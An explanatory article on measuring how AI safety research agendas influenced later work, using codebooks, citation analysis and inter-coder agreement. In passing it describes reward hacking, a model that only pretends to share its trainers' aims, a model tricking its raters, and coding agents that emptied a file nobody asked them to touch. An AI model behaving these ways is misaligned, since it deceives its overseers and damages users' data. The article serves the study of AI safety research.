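# Measuring the influence of AI safety research agendas through citations, grants and curricula

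## AI safety research agendas and what counts as influence

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, especially unintended harm. Since 2015, researchers and funders in the field have repeatedly published research agendas, in which they list problems and ask others to work on them. An agenda differs from a survey, which describes work already done, and from a project plan, which commits its authors to doing the work themselves, though many agendas contain a little of both. A listed problem is a problem in an agenda that an evaluator records as a separate item and follows over the years.

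To judge whether an agenda achieved anything, we need to know whether people went on to work on the problems it listed, and whether they would have done so anyway. Answering the first question means following later research over time, while the second requires a careful guess about what would have happened without the agenda. Evidence that people worked on the problems can easily be mistaken for evidence that the agenda led them to do so.

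### Four agendas

In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gathered AI researchers, economists and lawyers at a private conference. The conference led to a set of research priorities, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), has a short-term list and a long-term one. The short-term list includes forecasting which jobs machines will take, liability for self-driving cars, and four questions for computer scientists. These are verification (whether a system provably meets its formal specification), validity (whether a system that meets its specification can still behave badly), security (whether outsiders can manipulate the system) and control (whether people can still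 correct the system once it is running). The long-term list covers the same four questions for systems that would outdo people at most cognitive tasks.

The document covers a very wide range of topics and states more than once that its examples are not exhaustive. An evaluator who treated the whole document as the unit of analysis could count almost any later paper on AI and society as a response to it.

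The priorities accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter of the same title (2015). Thousands of people signed the letter, but signing did not commit them to doing any of the research. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter on 11 January of that year, but the institute's page for it now shows 28 October. A comparison of research before and after the letter would be off by nine months if it used the October date.

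The second agenda is narrower. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June 2016 by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five problems for researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data or experience. Dario Amodei said in an interview (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*) that he had found earlier work on how such systems go wrong scattered across literatures that had little to do with one another. He wanted one document that reviewed this work and set out what remained to be done. He also wanted it to be more concrete than the existing writing on machines smarter than humans, and tied to systems that people were already building or soon would. Each of the five problems therefore comes with suggested experiments, some small enough for a student to run.

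Two of the six, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, were also among the four authors of the third agenda. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, offered it as a revised and expanded list with five years of hindsight. It has four headings:

- **Robustness**: building models that withstand attackers, unusual situations and rare extreme events.
- **Monitoring**: detecting malicious use, keeping watch on a model's predictions and discovering functions nobody expected it to have.
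- **Alignment**: building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- **Systemic safety**: using machine learning against wider dangers to how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks or poor decisions by institutions.

In a later forum post, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author explained that they had tailored the paper to academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Hendrycks also described what success would look like more explicitly than most agenda authors have, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, that the problems needed thousands of researchers and that more than a third of the machine learning community should work on safety.

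A funder wrote the fourth. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited researchers to apply for roughly $40 million in grants across 21 research areas, and a companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives the motivation, eligibility criteria and example projects for each area. The areas fall into five clusters:

- attacking and defending language models
- studying sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that only pretends to share its trainers' aims
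- making the inner workings of models easier to read
- predicting behaviour from theory
- a remainder of alternative approaches

The funder starred eight areas it was especially eager to support and marked three with a dagger because applicants there faced a higher bar. Its staff acknowledged that the selection leaned towards areas their grant evaluators knew, and that they did not mean it as a list of the objectively most important directions. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so a search for its grants or calls has to use both names.

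The fourth agenda's list of topics came with funding, so later growth in work on a starred topic may have nothing to do with the guide's wording.

### The five problems of 2016

Later work often refers to the 2016 problems, so they need definitions. Amodei and colleagues illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and sorted them by where the designer's plan goes wrong.

A designer may choose the wrong objective, the quantity that training pushes the system to maximise. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because the objective does not include the vase. This problem is called **negative side effects**. A penalty for breaking the vase would fix only that case, and an office contains many other things the robot could damage. A penalty for every change to the surroundings would make the robot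 resist changes that people make.

In **reward hacking**, the objective covers the right thing, but the robot finds a shortcut to a high score. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make more of them.

**Scalable oversight** concerns cases where the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically check it often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could always be right by asking everyone in the building about every object, but people would find so many questions too disruptive. The research problem is to get good behaviour from a few answers that take effort to obtain and many clues that are easy to collect.

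The last two problems arise even when the objective is right, because the robot is still learning or has learned from the wrong examples. **Safe exploration** means trying new things without causing disaster. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. **Robustness to distributional shift** means coping with conditions unlike those of training. A robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals may use them in an office too. This is dangerous because systems in unfamiliar conditions often perform badly while remaining confident.

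The names for these problems changed. In the 2021 agenda, reward hacking appears as "proxy gaming", and side effects come under unintended consequences. One of the 21 areas in 2025 is "reward hacking of human oversight", in which a model tricks its human raters into giving it marks it has not earned. This term drift, a change in the words for a problem, happened within nine years and was partly the work of the same authors. A search for one fixed keyword would therefore fail to track a problem across the agendas.

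### Uptake and influence

Uptake is later work on a problem listed in a research agenda, whatever the reason. Influence is the part of that work that would not have happened, or would have happened later or differently, without the agenda.

Let W₁ be the amount of work on a problem in the years after the agenda came out, and W₀ the amount there would have been in those years without the agenda. Uptake is W₁, and influence on the amount of work is W₁ − W₀. Suppose researchers publish fifty papers on a problem in five years, and forty of them would have been written anyway. Uptake is then fifty papers and influence is ten. An evaluator can count the fifty papers but can only estimate how many would have been written without the agenda. Every method for measuring influence is ultimately a way of making that estimate.

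Comparing the number of papers written with and without an agenda misses some of the agenda's effects. If the agenda led to the same fifty papers appearing two years earlier, the difference would be zero over a long enough period. The difference would also be zero if the agenda changed only the papers' content, for example by leading researchers to test their methods in a kind of environment they would not otherwise have built.

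Safe exploration shows how much uptake and influence can differ. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of their five problems and pointed to existing literature reviews. The baseline W₀ was therefore already large. A steady run of papers on safe exploration after 2016 would show substantial uptake but would be weak evidence of influence. They found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, so growth in those areas would be stronger evidence of influence.

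Some earlier work did exist. Russell and colleagues had already described a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt so that it can clean it up again, an example they took from a 2010 textbook. This is reward hacking, although they did not call it that. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), the post announcing the 2016 paper, acknowledges that many of the problems were not new. Olah (2016), a co-author of the paper, wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that the machine learning community had already given most of them a good deal of thought.

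A more stubborn difficulty is that people who write agendas try to pick problems that are about to matter. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave three reasons for expecting its problems to grow: the promise of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), the move to more complex agents and environments, and the increasing autonomy of AI systems. Each of these would have pushed other researchers towards the same problems even without the agenda. So the better agenda writers are at forecasting, the larger W₀ (the work that would have happened anyway) is, and the more easily an evaluator will mistake their foresight for influence. Avoiding this mistake requires a comparison with similar problems that the agenda left out, or some other test of causation.

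Citation counts overstate an agenda's influence when researchers relabel work they had already planned. They may describe a project in the agenda's terms to please a funder or a reviewer, and cite the agenda even though it changed only the paper's introduction. Citation counts also miss some influence. A researcher may hear about one of the agenda's problems in a talk, work on it for three years and never cite the agenda.

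Both citations and grants link the agendas to one another. Amodei and colleagues cited the 2015 priorities in a short passage on other calls for safety work. That citation gives background and does not by itself suggest that the earlier list changed the later one. In their acknowledgements, they also recorded that a Future of Life Institute grant programme had supported their co-author Paul Christiano. A citation count would miss this grant, which may have mattered more than the citation.

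Uptake of a research agenda also does not show that the research succeeded. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) examines whether later papers address the future work that language processing researchers propose. It treats such follow-up as a useful signal, but not as a definitive record that anyone solved the problem.

### The steps from an agenda to a result

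In the most direct route from an agenda to a result, people read the agenda, some of them choose a problem it lists, they or others keep working on that problem, and someone gets a result. An indicator is an observable sign of uptake, and different indicators reflect different steps.

| Step | Where it leaves a trace | What leaves no trace there |
|---|---|---|
| People read the agenda | Course reading lists; citations that give background | Readers who neither teach it nor cite it |
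| Some choose a listed problem | Calls for proposals that adopt the agenda's wording; grants on the problem; citations where a paper builds on an idea from the agenda | Choices that came from a talk or a colleague |
| Work continues | Topic counts by year; citation clusters (groups of papers that cite one another heavily); later papers matched to the problem; workshops that recur | Work that goes on under a new name |
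| Somebody finds something | Scores on a testbed, meaning a shared environment or dataset for comparing methods; competition results; matched papers that report an answer | Failed attempts that nobody publishes |

An assigned reading is evidence that people have read an agenda, but not that they chose to work on its problems or made progress on them. A call for proposals shows that a funder's staff have read an agenda and chosen a problem, even though no researcher has yet acted. Building a testbed shows that someone chose the problem, and scores on it show whether methods are improving. Testbeds can also be traced to an agenda unusually precisely. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed a suite of toy environments in which careless agents run into harm while exploring but clever ones can predict the danger. If someone later builds that suite and credits the paper, that is much stronger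 evidence of a link than a shared keyword.

A grant can also draw in a researcher who has read only the funder's summary of an agenda. The agenda still influences that researcher's work through the funder, but an evaluator who looks only for citations would miss this influence.

### Who needs the answer

Funders need to know about influence, and uptake alone can mislead them. Coefficient Giving compares causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, with neglectedness judged by how much philanthropic money a cause already attracts. If many researchers would have taken up a problem anyway, funding an agenda on it achieved little, however many papers followed. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for safety funding. The number of applications is evidence of that demand, but it does not show how many applicants changed direction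 because of the call.

Agenda authors also want to know how much influence each problem on their list had, because they have to decide how to write the next list. A problem may get more attention than others on the same list because it comes with suggested experiments, has a narrow scope or has funding available, and authors can do something about each of these.

Newcomers can manage with a measure of uptake alone. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that researchers who accept that safety matters often cannot tell which problems to prioritise. A student choosing a thesis topic mainly needs to know whether a listed problem has an active community, was worked on and then dropped, or was never taken up. Uptake shows this, but not why a problem was never taken up. The problem may be too hard or too vague to start on, or nobody may have got round to it.

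## Turning an agenda into problems that can be tracked

Before counting anything, an evaluator has to turn the text of an agenda into a list of items, each with a rule for deciding whether a later paper is about it. The preparation goes in this order:

1. Choose the unit: a heading, an approach under that heading, or a suggested experiment.
2. Write a rule for what counts as work on each item.
3. List the other names people use for it.
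4. Record how much work existed before the agenda.
5. Choose comparison problems, meaning similar problems that the agenda did not list.
6. Fix what will count as "taken up", "sustained" and "unworked".

The evaluator should finish all six steps before reading the later papers. Someone who already knows which papers followed will tend to word the items so that those papers fit.

### Choosing the unit

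In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues discuss five approaches under the heading "Avoiding negative side effects" and then suggest experiments. One approach is an impact regularizer, an extra term in the objective that penalises the agent for changing its surroundings. The simplest version penalises the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state sᵢ and the initial state s₀. A better version compares the future under the agent's actual behaviour with the future if it had stayed passive, so that it penalises only the changes the agent caused. But "passive" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. In the first suggested experiment, which is much narrower, an agent has to move a block through a toy environment full of vases without being told to avoid them. The layout changes in every episode.

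The same research can therefore score differently depending on the level. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) cites the 2016 paper and proposes a penalty based on how many states the agent has made unreachable, compared with a baseline. It counts as work on the heading and on the impact regularizer, but a coder looking for a randomised obstacle course may well reject it.

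Headings are easy to recognise, even when vocabulary changes, but they are so broad that almost all of them appear to have been taken up. They also don't show which questions people worked on. *Prioritising health research in KwaZulu-Natal* sorted 1,018 priority questions and 1,235 project titles into 32 themes. Clinical management accounted for about 18% of the projects and only 4% of the questions, but these totals don't show whether any project addressed a particular question.

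Tracking the experiments an agenda proposes has the opposite fault. A match is easy to verify and is fairly direct evidence of the agenda's influence, but most experiments will look ignored, even where researchers pursued the problem by other means.

Approaches are usually the best main unit. They are specific enough to rule out papers that don't address them, and they do not depend on one piece of equipment. An evaluator can also combine the papers under each approach into a total for the heading, counting each paper once, but cannot divide a heading's total by approach without rereading the papers. Experiments can have their own rows.

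Each heading also needs a row for work that fits none of its approaches. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that write and run code. In one task, the user asked for a script that would append one file to another and could safely run twice. The agent met the request by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Four agents completed 95% of such tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm in question. This is research on side effects, but it measures the problem without proposing a remedy, so none of the five approaches covers it.

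### Writing the inclusion rule

The rules go into a codebook, a table coders use to classify what they read. *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions*, an interview study, used a common layout for each code: a label, a short description, when to use it, when not to use it, and an example. For agendas, the "when not to use it" entry matters most because related problems share vocabulary.

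Side effects and safe exploration, for example, both involve an agent damaging things, but Amodei and colleagues class side effects among the problems that remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A coder can therefore put a paper under side effects if the harm would persist after the agent had finished learning, and under safe exploration if the harm comes from trying things out. The label "safe reinforcement learning" is not enough to decide between them, because *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses it both for avoiding catastrophic mistakes during training and for making the trained system obey constraints.

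A second rule comes from *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*. The judge, in that case a language model, had to name the exact action the earlier paper requested and then find the sentence in the later abstract that reports doing it. Without such a sentence, the match was "partial" at most. For example, the suggestion to learn an impact regularizer asks for a penalty trained over many tasks so that it carries over to new ones. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein learned a separate reward function that penalises side effects. That is a learned penalty, but the match stays "partial" unless the coder also finds evidence of training over many tasks.

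The codebook should come from the agenda itself rather than from a summary, which may leave parts out. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) keeps two of the original's five approaches to side effects and none of its experiments. Coders should also try the rules on a few papers first. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* used such a pilot to check whether units were too broad or too narrow and whether neighbouring codes overlapped.

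### Later names and earlier work

Work on side effects soon acquired new names. Relative reachability was followed by attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this work, cites the 2016 paper and uses "conservative agency" as the group's name. Because scalable oversight is a separate problem in the 2016 paper, a keyword search of titles could easily lead to the 2026 paper being classified under that problem instead of side effects.

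Other recent work has no visible tie to the agenda. Chen and colleagues call their subject "harmful success", and list neighbouring papers on "overeager" agents, "out-of-scope" actions and "action-boundary violations". *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests office assistants that handle email, calendars and support tickets, and uses the term "collateral damage". Neither paper cites the 2016 agenda or uses the phrase "negative side effects" in its abstract, so a citation search misses both, as does a search of abstracts for that phrase. The remedy is to read the related-work sections of the newest papers, add the names they use to the search, and repeat until no new ones turn up. Acknowledgements are also worth recording. Chen and colleagues, for example, thank the technical safety programme of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

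The evaluator should count earlier work separately for each row, because the amount varies within a heading. Safe exploration is well studied, for example, but Amodei and colleagues cite nothing in their paragraphs on trusted policies and human oversight. Their references are only a starting point, so the evaluator should also run the same search, with the same names, on the years before the agenda. Full dates are better than years, since a paper from early 2016 cannot be a response to one from June of that year.

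### The codebook rows

The tables below split the two headings into the approaches and experiments that Amodei and colleagues propose. The last column of each lists earlier work they mention.

**Avoiding negative side effects**

| Item | Count a paper that | Leave out | Names to search for | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define an impact regularizer | Penalises change to the surroundings by a formula the designers wrote | Penalties for one named kind of damage | Impact measure, low impact, relative reachability, attainable utility | Reachability analysis; informal writing on "low impact agents" |
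| Learn an impact regularizer | Trains such a penalty over many tasks for use on new ones | Transfer of the main task itself | Learned side-effect penalty | Transfer of learned models of an environment |
| Penalize influence | Keeps the agent out of positions where it could easily do damage, such as taking water into a room of electronics | Work that rewards influence | Empowerment, power-seeking | Empowerment, usually as a quantity to maximise |
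| Multi-agent approaches | Protects the interests of other people or agents, or makes the agent's goal easy to infer | Cooperation studied only for higher scores | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, empathic learning | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
| Reward uncertainty | Leaves the agent unsure of its objective and expecting random changes to be bad | Uncertainty used only to speed up learning | Uncertain reward, preferences inferred from the initial state | Methods that improve on a cautious baseline policy |
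| Experiment: obstacle course | Tests untold avoidance with a fixed goal and changing obstacles | A single fixed layout ("partial") | Side-effects environment, gridworld | Environments with lava, rooms and keys |
| Experiment: real settings | Tries a side-effect penalty in a real environment or a new application | Tests of agents that have no such method | Real-world side effects, transfer | None named |
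| Other | Concerns side effects but fits no row above | Harm that a user or attacker sought | Harmful success, collateral damage, overeager, out-of-scope | Search needed |

**Safe exploration**

| Item | Count a paper that | Leave out | Names to search for | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive criteria | Trains for something other than average reward, such as the worst case, to prevent rare disasters | Bonuses for exploring more | Risk-sensitive, worst-case, variance penalty | A large literature with its own reviews |
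| Demonstrations | Uses expert examples to reduce exploration or keep it near a known policy | Imitation with no exploration risk at stake | Apprenticeship learning, inverse reinforcement learning | Several methods |
| Simulated exploration | Learns about danger in a simulator, then explores cautiously outside it | Simulation used only to save time | Safe transfer from simulation | Simulator training, already common for robots |
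| Bounded exploration | Lets the agent roam only where it can recover or the harm is limited | Limits that apply only after training | Reversible, ergodic or constrained exploration | Several methods |
| Trusted policy oversight | Allows only actions from which a trusted policy could recover | Checks by people | Backup policy, shielding | None cited |
| Human oversight | Refers risky exploratory actions to a person | People who only score finished behaviour | Human intervention, human in the loop | None cited |
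| Experiment: suite of environments | Builds or uses several toy environments with different, foreseeable catastrophes | A single hazard | Safe exploration benchmark | Helicopter competitions, Mars rover simulations |
| Other | Concerns harm during learning but fits no row above | Harm that perfect learning would not remove | Safe reinforcement learning | Search needed |

Some papers belong in two rows. Attainable utility preservation began as a formula for impact, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* applies it to an agent's influence. Coders should record both rows and mark one as primary. They should look more closely at testbeds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains an environment for irreversible side effects, modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provides a more complex one for measuring progress. Each fully matches the obstacle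 course only if the layout changes between episodes.

The other headings split in the same way, but into different numbers of suggested approaches. Reward hacking has ten, twice as many as side effects. A heading with many speculative suggestions will tend to have a lower share of them taken up, so that share is a poor measure of how much attention the heading received.

### Choosing comparison problems

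*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) is a good model. The researchers matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at a statistically indistinguishable rate in each of the ten years before the prize. They compared growth on six measures: papers, citations, citations of the leading scientists, scientists who stayed, newcomers, and stars of the wider discipline.

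An agenda study can copy this on a smaller scale, perhaps counting only papers and newcomers. It will work better for safe exploration, which had a history to match, than for side effects, where ten years of near-zero counts would match almost any obscure problem. The comparison problem must also be one the agenda did not address. This rules out inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Although it seems closely related, the 2016 paper recommends it under both headings, so work on it would also have grown if the agenda had succeeded.

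### Fixing the thresholds

A result can change drastically depending on whether an evaluator counts the problems that were answered or those that were taken up. In *Research priorities to enhance life for people with spinal cord injury*, the research team checked 56 questions against published reviews and judged only one of them answered, although several others had partial evidence. "Answered" is a far stricter standard than "taken up", so an evaluator who confuses the two will report that problems were neglected when researchers had worked on them.

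These definitions would do as a default:

- **Taken up**: at least three full matches, from at least two teams with no author in common, one of them without any of the agenda's authors.
- **Sustained**: taken up, with a full match in at least four of five consecutive years.
- **Unworked**: no full or partial match within five years, after a search under every listed name.

Anything in between gets its own label, such as "some work". The numbers are conventions, so the evaluator should report how the results change under a looser and a stricter set. Requiring an outside team is not very demanding, at least in language processing, where *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* found no shared author for 93% of the followed-up items. The label "unworked" needs more caution, because a failed search does not prove that nobody did the work. That study found no candidate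 paper for 16% of its items and counted them as not addressed.

### Checking one coder against another

Two people should code the same sample separately, without seeing each other's answers. The share of papers on which they agree is misleading by itself, because two coders who mostly answer "no" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form given in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, with pₑ for chance agreement, it is

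κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance, given how often each coder says "match". Suppose two coders judge 100 papers against the impact regularizer row:

| | B: match | B: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: match** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: no match** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 papers, so pₒ = 0.85. By chance, both would say "match" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and "no match" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so pₑ = 0.60. Kappa is then 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. This is "substantial" on a widely used scale but only "moderate" on the stricter scale that *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* takes from McHugh.

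Kappa can also be very low when coders hardly disagree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.027. Nearly all answers were the same, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. Narrow rows in an agenda study will have this problem, since most candidate papers won't match them. It helps to include plenty of likely matches in the sample and to publish the whole table of counts.

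Where coders disagree matters more than their agreement score. The two annotators in the language-processing study reached a kappa of 0.38. Much of their disagreement was over 50 near-misses, of which one annotator accepted none and the other accepted 46%. They evidently differed on whether adjacent work counts, and a clearer rule could fix that. The disagreement also affects the study's estimate of how many items were followed up, which falls from 50% to about 37% when adjusted to the stricter annotator. After revising a rule, coders should test it on papers they haven't coded, because they will remember their decisions about the old ones.

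### Agendas of different ages

By December 2026, researchers had had ten years to respond to the 2016 agenda, five for "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and less than two for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that observation stops before some of the events have had time to happen. A problem from 2025 with no matches therefore counts as "too early to tell" rather than "unworked".

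In the language-processing study, the median wait among items with a follow-up was two years, and 79% of these items had one within five years. Some of the very long waits may come from errors in publication dates. But the figures leave out items whose follow-up has yet to appear, so true delays may be longer.

The simplest correction is to compare agendas at the same age, for instance by counting only the first two years after each was published. This discards most of the data on older agendas. A survival estimate uses all of it by calculating, for each year, the share of unmatched items still under observation that received their first match. Suppose one agenda has 10 items and five years of follow-up, and another has 20 items and two years. In the first year 6 of the 30 items get a match, and in the second year 6 of the remaining 24 do. Only the older agenda has data for the third year,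 when 1 of its 6 remaining items gets a match. The estimated share still without a match after three years is 24/30 × 18/24 × 5/6 = 50%. Dividing the 17 unmatched items by the total of 30 would give 57%. The survival estimate assumes that the newer agenda's items will attract work at the same pace as the older one's, which is doubtful in a field that has grown as much as AI safety.

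## Counting citations and reading what each one does

Once an evaluator has a codebook, citations are the easiest indicator to collect, because databases have already gathered them. But someone still has to clean the list of citing papers, sample from it, and read the citing passages to find out which papers worked on a listed problem.

### Getting the citing papers

Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are free to search and cover most AI research, including preprints (papers posted online before or instead of formal publication).

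| Database | How to get the list | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Find the agenda and follow the "Cited by" link | Each search shows at most 1,000 results, so collect a longer list year by year |
| Semantic Scholar | Query its programming interface with the agenda's preprint identifier | It supplies citing sentences and labels for them, but only for papers whose text it has |
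| OpenAlex | Look up the agenda's record, then filter all works for those that cite it | A preprint and its published version may have separate records |

The three totals will differ. Google Scholar's is usually the largest because it includes theses, reports and working papers as well as articles. The databases also differ in how many reference lists they can extract, how well they match garbled references to the right records, and how quickly they add new papers. No single total is correct, so it is better to pool the three lists, remove duplicates and report how many papers came from only one database.

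A citation count is of little use without a database and a date. In an undated blog review of the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, the reviewer gave its Google Scholar count as 3,661. A copy of the post dates from August 2025, so the figure was more than a year old by December 2026. An evaluator could use it to plan a sample of the thousands of citing papers, but not to follow a trend. A count with both a database and a date is hard to find for the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues. A comparison of the two agendas would need counts taken on the same day.

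An author's citation total does not show how many citations a particular research agenda received. Rankless' *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile page that draws on OpenAlex data, lists 15,200 citations for 108 papers and 637 "indexed" citations for 12 papers. The second figure includes only citations from indexed papers that other papers have cited in turn. The first total is about 24 times the second, partly because of this rule and partly because the two cover different sets of papers.

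The evaluator also has to decide which kinds of document count. In *The State of NLP Literature*, Mohammad (2019) combined Google Scholar citation counts with the ACL Anthology, a list of language-processing papers, both as they stood in June 2019. Mohammad removed forewords, schedules, obituaries and other non-research items from the anthology's approximately 50,000 entries, leaving 44,896. Papers that cite an agenda need a similar filter, with the rule written down so that someone else can apply it later and get a comparable total.

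### Merging versions and removing self-citations

Both the agendas and the papers that cite them can have duplicate records. Amodei and colleagues posted two versions of their agenda, in June and July 2016, and Hendrycks and colleagues posted five versions of theirs between September 2021 and June 2022. If a database has more than one record for an agenda, the evaluator should combine the citing papers from all of them. Each citing paper may also appear as a preprint, a workshop paper and a journal article. Matching on identifiers catches most of these duplicates. For the rest, the evaluator can compare titles and first authors, then check the doubtful pairs by eye. The merged record should keep the earliest date.

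*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) illustrates several ways a citation analysis can go wrong. Its title begins with the full title of the 2016 agenda, so a loose title match could merge the two. Raji and Dobbe describe it as a workshop paper, and its newest references date from 2020, so an evaluator who relied on the 2024 posting date would probably place the work several years too late. Its reference list contains "AI Safety Gridworlds" twice. Anyone counting references instead of citing papers would credit that testbed with two citations from one paper.

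A self-citation is one where the citing paper shares an author with the cited work. Removing self-citations automatically is risky because databases confuse people with similar names. For this reason, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked the authors they surveyed to tick a box if a reference was their own work, which they did for 7.3% of references. The 2016 agenda has only six authors and the 2021 agenda only four, so an evaluator can check the matches by hand.

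Self-citations deserve a separate line in the results because they are often the citations that matter most. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, treated a shared author as evidence that the new paper extends the old one. An agenda's authors may well be the first to work on its problems, and a total without self-citations would miss that work. But the outside-team rule for "taken up" excludes self-citations, so the evaluator needs totals with and without them.

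### Allowing for the growth of the field

If the field is growing, an agenda will get more citations every year even if the level of interest in it stays constant. The simplest correction is to divide the number of citing papers in a year by the number of AI papers in the same database and year. Suppose that 100 of 20,000 AI papers cite an agenda in one year, and 240 of 80,000 do so six years later. The count has more than doubled, but the share has fallen from 0.5% to 0.3%.

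Yearly figures can also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the agenda. Mohammad found that more language-processing papers were published in alternate years because some large conferences took place only every second year. Averaging over two years removes most of this fluctuation. Citations can also rise steeply when many newcomers enter a field, even if no established researcher changes direction. Of the authors who published in the anthology in 2018, 44.9% were doing so for the first time.

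Reference lists have also become longer. The main language-processing conferences began to allow unlimited references in 2010 and 2011. In *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found that authors used the extra room disproportionately for citations that had nothing to do with their methods. An agenda can gain citations this way even if nobody's research changes. Dividing an agenda's citations by the total number of references in that year's AI papers, instead of by the number of papers, corrects for growth in both the number of papers and the length of their reference lists. Any remaining rise may still have causes other than the agenda, and only a causal test can separate them from the agenda's effect.

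### Schemes for citation function

A citation's function is its role in the citing paper, such as giving background or supplying an idea the authors build on. Researchers have proposed many schemes for classifying it, and an evaluator's findings can depend on which scheme they use.

Valenzuela and colleagues used four labels in increasing order of importance: related work, comparison, using the work, and extending it. They called the first two "incidental" and the last two "important". An expert labelled 465 citations between language-processing papers and rated only 14.6% of them important. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed on the four labels 83.6% of the time and on the simpler division 93.9% of the time. If both experts called 14.6% of citations important, 93.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.76. That is good, but less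 impressive than the raw percentage.

They then trained a classifier, a program that assigns the labels automatically, on features such as how often the paper mentions the cited work and in which sections. It reached a precision of 65% at a recall of 90%. Precision is the share of flagged citations that really are important, and recall is the share of important citations that the classifier flags. Among 1,000 citations, 146 of them important, it would find about 131 and flag another 71 by mistake. The raw output would suggest that 20% were important instead of 14.6%. An evaluator can correct for this:

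estimated true number = number flagged × precision / recall

The corrected count here is 202 × 0.65 / 0.90, or about 146. The correction works only if the precision and recall come from a hand-checked sample of the same agenda's citations, because precision falls when the category is rarer.

Lemire (2015), a computer scientist who had collected volunteers' labels for an earlier study of influential references, reported that Semantic Scholar had put the approach into practice for ordinary users. Its "highly influential" label helps readers find papers worth reading first. But the categories behind this research suit papers that present methods better than they suit agendas, which mostly describe problems. A researcher who spends three years on reward hacking because of the 2016 paper may have no algorithm from it to use or extend.

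Jurgens and colleagues have a category that fits better, called motivation. It covers citations to work that illustrates a need, for instance for data, goals or methods. Their other five categories are background, uses, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. Of the 1,969 citations they labelled, 1,021 were background and only 98 were motivation, even though they had searched for extra examples of the rarer categories.

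Their classifier had a macro F1 score of 0.53, while always answering "background" would have scored 0.09. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 averages this over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Many of the remaining errors arose because the evidence lay outside the citing sentence. In one example, the authors introduce a dataset that maps German nouns to ImageNet, a large image collection, and cite ImageNet only in the next sentence, where they describe it. The citing sentence looks like background, but the one before it shows that they built on ImageNet.

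Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, raised the score on the same six functions to 67.9 out of 100 by also training the classifier to predict which section a citation came from and whether a sentence needed a citation. They published a larger dataset of 11,020 citations with only three categories (background, method and result comparison), on which the classifier scored 84.0.

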